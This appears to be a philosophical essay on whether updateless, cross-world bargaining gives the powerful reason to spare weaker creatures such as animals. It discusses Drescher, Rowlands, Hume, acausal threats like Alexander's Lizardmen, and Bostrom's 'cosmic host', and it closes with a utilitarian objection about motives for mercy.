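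Updateless choice was supposed to give the king such a reason, because it means acting on the policy that was best before he learned his position. Even if he was once unsure whether he would rule, he can never have been unsure whether he was a hen, because anyone who can consider a policy can already reason. To include hens, he would have to choose from a point of view earlier than any he could have had. The soul Rowlands imagines has that point of view, but Rowlands uses it to think about fairness and does not suppose that anyone was ever in the soul's place.

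### Where Drescher draws the line

Readers of *Good and Real* report that Drescher favours protecting a wide range of beings but excludes those that make no choices, because the symmetry between them and us breaks down. In his 2009 talk, he describes choosing as considering what would happen if one took various actions, and selecting one by how desirable its results would be. His example is a simple simulated creature that goes right to get some fruit instead of left over a cliff. A crow or a rat can probably choose in this sense. A newborn baby perhaps cannot, so this criterion may protect some animals better than it protects babies.

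The argument for sparing weaker creatures is that if a man thinks it best to crush them, beings as far above him as he is above them would think it best to crush him. Rowlands imagines aliens who want to farm humans for meat and whose intelligence exceeds ours by about as much as ours exceeds a dog's. We would like them to spare every creature that can reason. That rule would protect us completely without protecting dogs, so it seems to be in our interest to draw the line just below ourselves.

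But the aliens can do the same by sparing only creatures that have some mental ability we lack. A man who hopes for mercy from them should therefore avoid the rule "spare those who are roughly like me". His safest alternative is a rule that protects creatures far less capable than he is. This may be the best self-interested argument for protecting animals, but it is only as strong as his belief that he might face a superior, and that the superior reasons about him as he reasons about dogs.

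Hume imagined creatures that can reason but are too weak ever to resist people. If they are weak in every possible world, no counterpart of theirs will ever have a human being at its mercy, so people have nothing to gain from a bargain with them. Drescher's argument could still protect them, because people may be as weak compared with the aliens as the creatures are compared with people. But there may be a being so powerful that no other being in any world is more powerful, and the argument gives that being no reason to spare anyone.

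### The choice of probabilities

Reasoning parties may get very different terms even when each could have been strong. Suppose A is the strong one with probability q, and B is the strong one otherwise. An evening of torment is again worth 1 to the strong one and −100 to the weak one. Before they learn who is strong, they bargain over how often each will hold back if he is strong, and both will keep the agreement. Without an agreement, the strong one will torment the weak one every evening.

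Let x be the share of evenings on which A holds back when he is strong. B will agree to hold back every evening when he is strong, so A's expected gain per evening is 100(1 − q) − qx and B's is 100qx − (1 − q). The Nash solution makes the product of these gains as large as possible, which happens when

x = 10,001(1 − q)/(200q)

or when x is 1, if the formula gives more than 1.

| Chance that A is the strong one | Evenings A holds back when strong | Evenings B holds back when strong |
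|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | All |
| 98% | All | All |
| 99% | 51% | All |
| 99.5% | 25% | All |
| 99.9% | 5% | All |
| 100% | None | Never strong |

Uncertainty protects B well as long as he has at least a 2 per cent chance of being strong. Below that, his terms get rapidly worse, even though an evening of torment hurts him just as much. Better terms go to the party who was likelier to have power, rather than to the party who has more of it, as in an ordinary bargain.

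The result depends on who chooses the probabilities and how. If a slaveholder considers only worlds with roughly the history of his own, people like him will own slaves in nearly all of them, so he needs to concede very little. If he considers every world that can be described without contradiction, he can match each one with one where the positions are reversed. If he then gives both worlds the same weight, q is one half and the terms are equal. If he weights them equally because it would be unfair to favour himself, he has relied on the impartiality that the bargain was meant to produce. If he does so for some other reason, such as a theory about how common each kind of world is, the slaves' protection depends on whether that theory is true.

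### Threats from beings who do not exist

Letting merely possible beings into the bargain also lets in possible torturers. Alexander noticed this after proposing that children agree in the womb not to bully one another. For all a fetus knows, he wrote, Lizardmen rule the world and keep a few human slaves. Perhaps they torture every human who did not promise before birth to devote all his time and energy to creating Lizardmen if he found that there were none.

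Suppose the fetus gives the Lizardmen a 1 per cent chance of existing, a life spent creating them would reduce his welfare by 50, and the torture would reduce it by 10,000. Promising then reduces his welfare by 49.5 on average, and refusing reduces it by 100. An updateless chooser who accepts these figures should make the promise and, after being born into a world like ours, keep it by working to create Lizardmen. Other possible beings might torture anyone who did create Lizardmen, but the threats might not cancel out. And a possible being can threaten any amount of torture, so anyone who weighs each threat on its merits will always be vulnerable to a worse one.

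The bargain needs a general policy of refusing such demands. If the Lizardmen torture people only to make them comply, and torture takes them any effort, they have no reason to torture people they know will refuse. Without such a policy, the beings most willing to hurt others would have the most influence over the terms, and weak creatures that threaten nobody would have the least.

It is hard to say exactly what the policy should refuse. A natural rule is to refuse demands backed by harm that the other side would do only to get its way, but this puts sadists in a better bargaining position than blackmailers. If the Lizardmen enjoy torture, they would do it without any demand, so their offer to stop counts as a concession.

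The distinction also has an awkward result in the farm example. If the weak man would enjoy tormenting the strong man in a world where he had power, he gives something up by holding back there, and can ask for mercy in this world in return. If he is too kind to enjoy it, and would do it only to enforce mercy in this world, the strong man can call that a threat and ignore it. The theorist could avoid this result by ruling that nobody is entitled to torment anyone, so that neither man has to offer the other anything to stop. But then the rule against torment comes before the bargain, as it does in Gauthier's proviso.

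### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom starts from norms instead of separate deals. He observes that communities with their own norms exist inside larger ones, as a family belongs to a society and a society to humanity. At the highest level there may be norms set by what he calls the *cosmic host*, the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate all of existence. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or people running a simulation we live in. Their norms would form a "higher morality" that could correct ours.

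He compares our position to that of a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker has to please the junior manager, but it helps to know what the senior manager wants, because that affects how the junior one will react. Members of the host might coordinate by meeting, by caring what other civilizations think of them, or by reasoning about one another's choices at a distance.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024), a draft mainly about what kind of superintelligent AI people should build, argues that a cosmic host probably exists. The host might care about places it does not control, either from benevolence or because one member expects better treatment from another depending on what happens there. Bostrom also thinks people could have moral reasons to respect the host's norms, just as you may have reason to leave the window of a sleeping compartment open when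 the other passengers want it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it.

If the host cares about nonhuman animals, as Bostrom says it may, they could have an ally far more powerful than any farmer. In the earlier draft, he suggests saving a bumblebee that has strayed into your house as a way to cooperate "with the great unknown". He does not think you must calculate a bee's value and devote your life to rescuing bees. A future with some concern for the weak seems to him much less bleak than one with none, and he hopes a modest amount would be enough for all lesser beings.

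But the host's norms could also favour the strong. Bostrom lists several ways the host might share out influence, including one vote per person, one per civilization, one per joule of free energy, and more votes for the more powerful. He warns against insisting on whichever scheme seems fairest to us. If influence follows power, a bee gets whatever the most powerful beings choose to give it, as it does on Earth. In the earlier draft, he says that higher morality may require some care for those who are "contingently" down, and puts a question mark after the word. If that care is limited to the contingently weak, it would cover a poor man who might have been rich, but perhaps not a bee, which could hardly have been anything else.

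A related and more hopeful proposal is that civilizations that will never meet can still use ordinary moral reasoning to work out which norms nearly all of them could accept. One likely norm is that nobody should cross boundaries such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a country's border without consent. A hen has a skin too, so this norm might protect her even if she has no policy. But a bacterium has a membrane, and neither she nor it can consent, so the civilizations would still have to decide whose boundaries matter. The norm's supporters also do not expect everyone to follow it automatically.

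A being that is certain of its supremacy has little reason to join the bargain. One reply is that few beings can be certain of this, and that others may punish cruelty out of pride or honour even when doing so harms them. But a very small doubt gives a powerful being a reason for mercy only if its counterpart's policy matches its own almost perfectly. There is no reason to expect doubt and punishment to cancel the advantages of power exactly. Some people who take these bargains seriously accept this and give more weight to the norms of the powerful.

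### Mercy for the wrong reason

Even if all these difficulties had solutions and the bargain protected every creature that can suffer, a utilitarian could still object that it gives the strong man the wrong reason for mercy. The strong man would spare the weak man because of what might happen in other worlds to himself or to things he cares about, when the obvious reason is that the weak man is in agony. Carruthers accepts a similar point about animals. He says that common sense condemns cruelty to a cat because of what is done to the cat, and that contractualists face a difficulty if they cannot explain this.

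Bostrom's account of moral motivation suggests an answer. He thinks people can come to value something for its own sake because it has reliably led to other rewards, which he calls "intrinsification". A child might begin by being kind to avoid a scolding and end up caring about the people she is kind to. Morality may even require this change, in which case someone who helps others only from fear of punishment is morally defective. Parties to a bargain across worlds would also have good reason to want it, because a man who cares about the people he could harm will not recalculate his chances of being weak every time he is tempted. The bargain could therefore recommend that the strong man become someone who spares the weak man simply because the weak man is suffering.

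This answers the complaint about motives well, but it does not answer the complaint about what makes cruelty wrong, because the bargain still determines whose suffering people ought to care about. Suppose the strong man becomes truly compassionate, then learns that no powerful being in any world cares about lobsters and that no lobster could ever have been in his place. He will probably still spare them, because he now cares about pain wherever he finds it. A utilitarian will say he is right to spare them, but on the bargaining view he would do nothing wrong if he boiled them alive.
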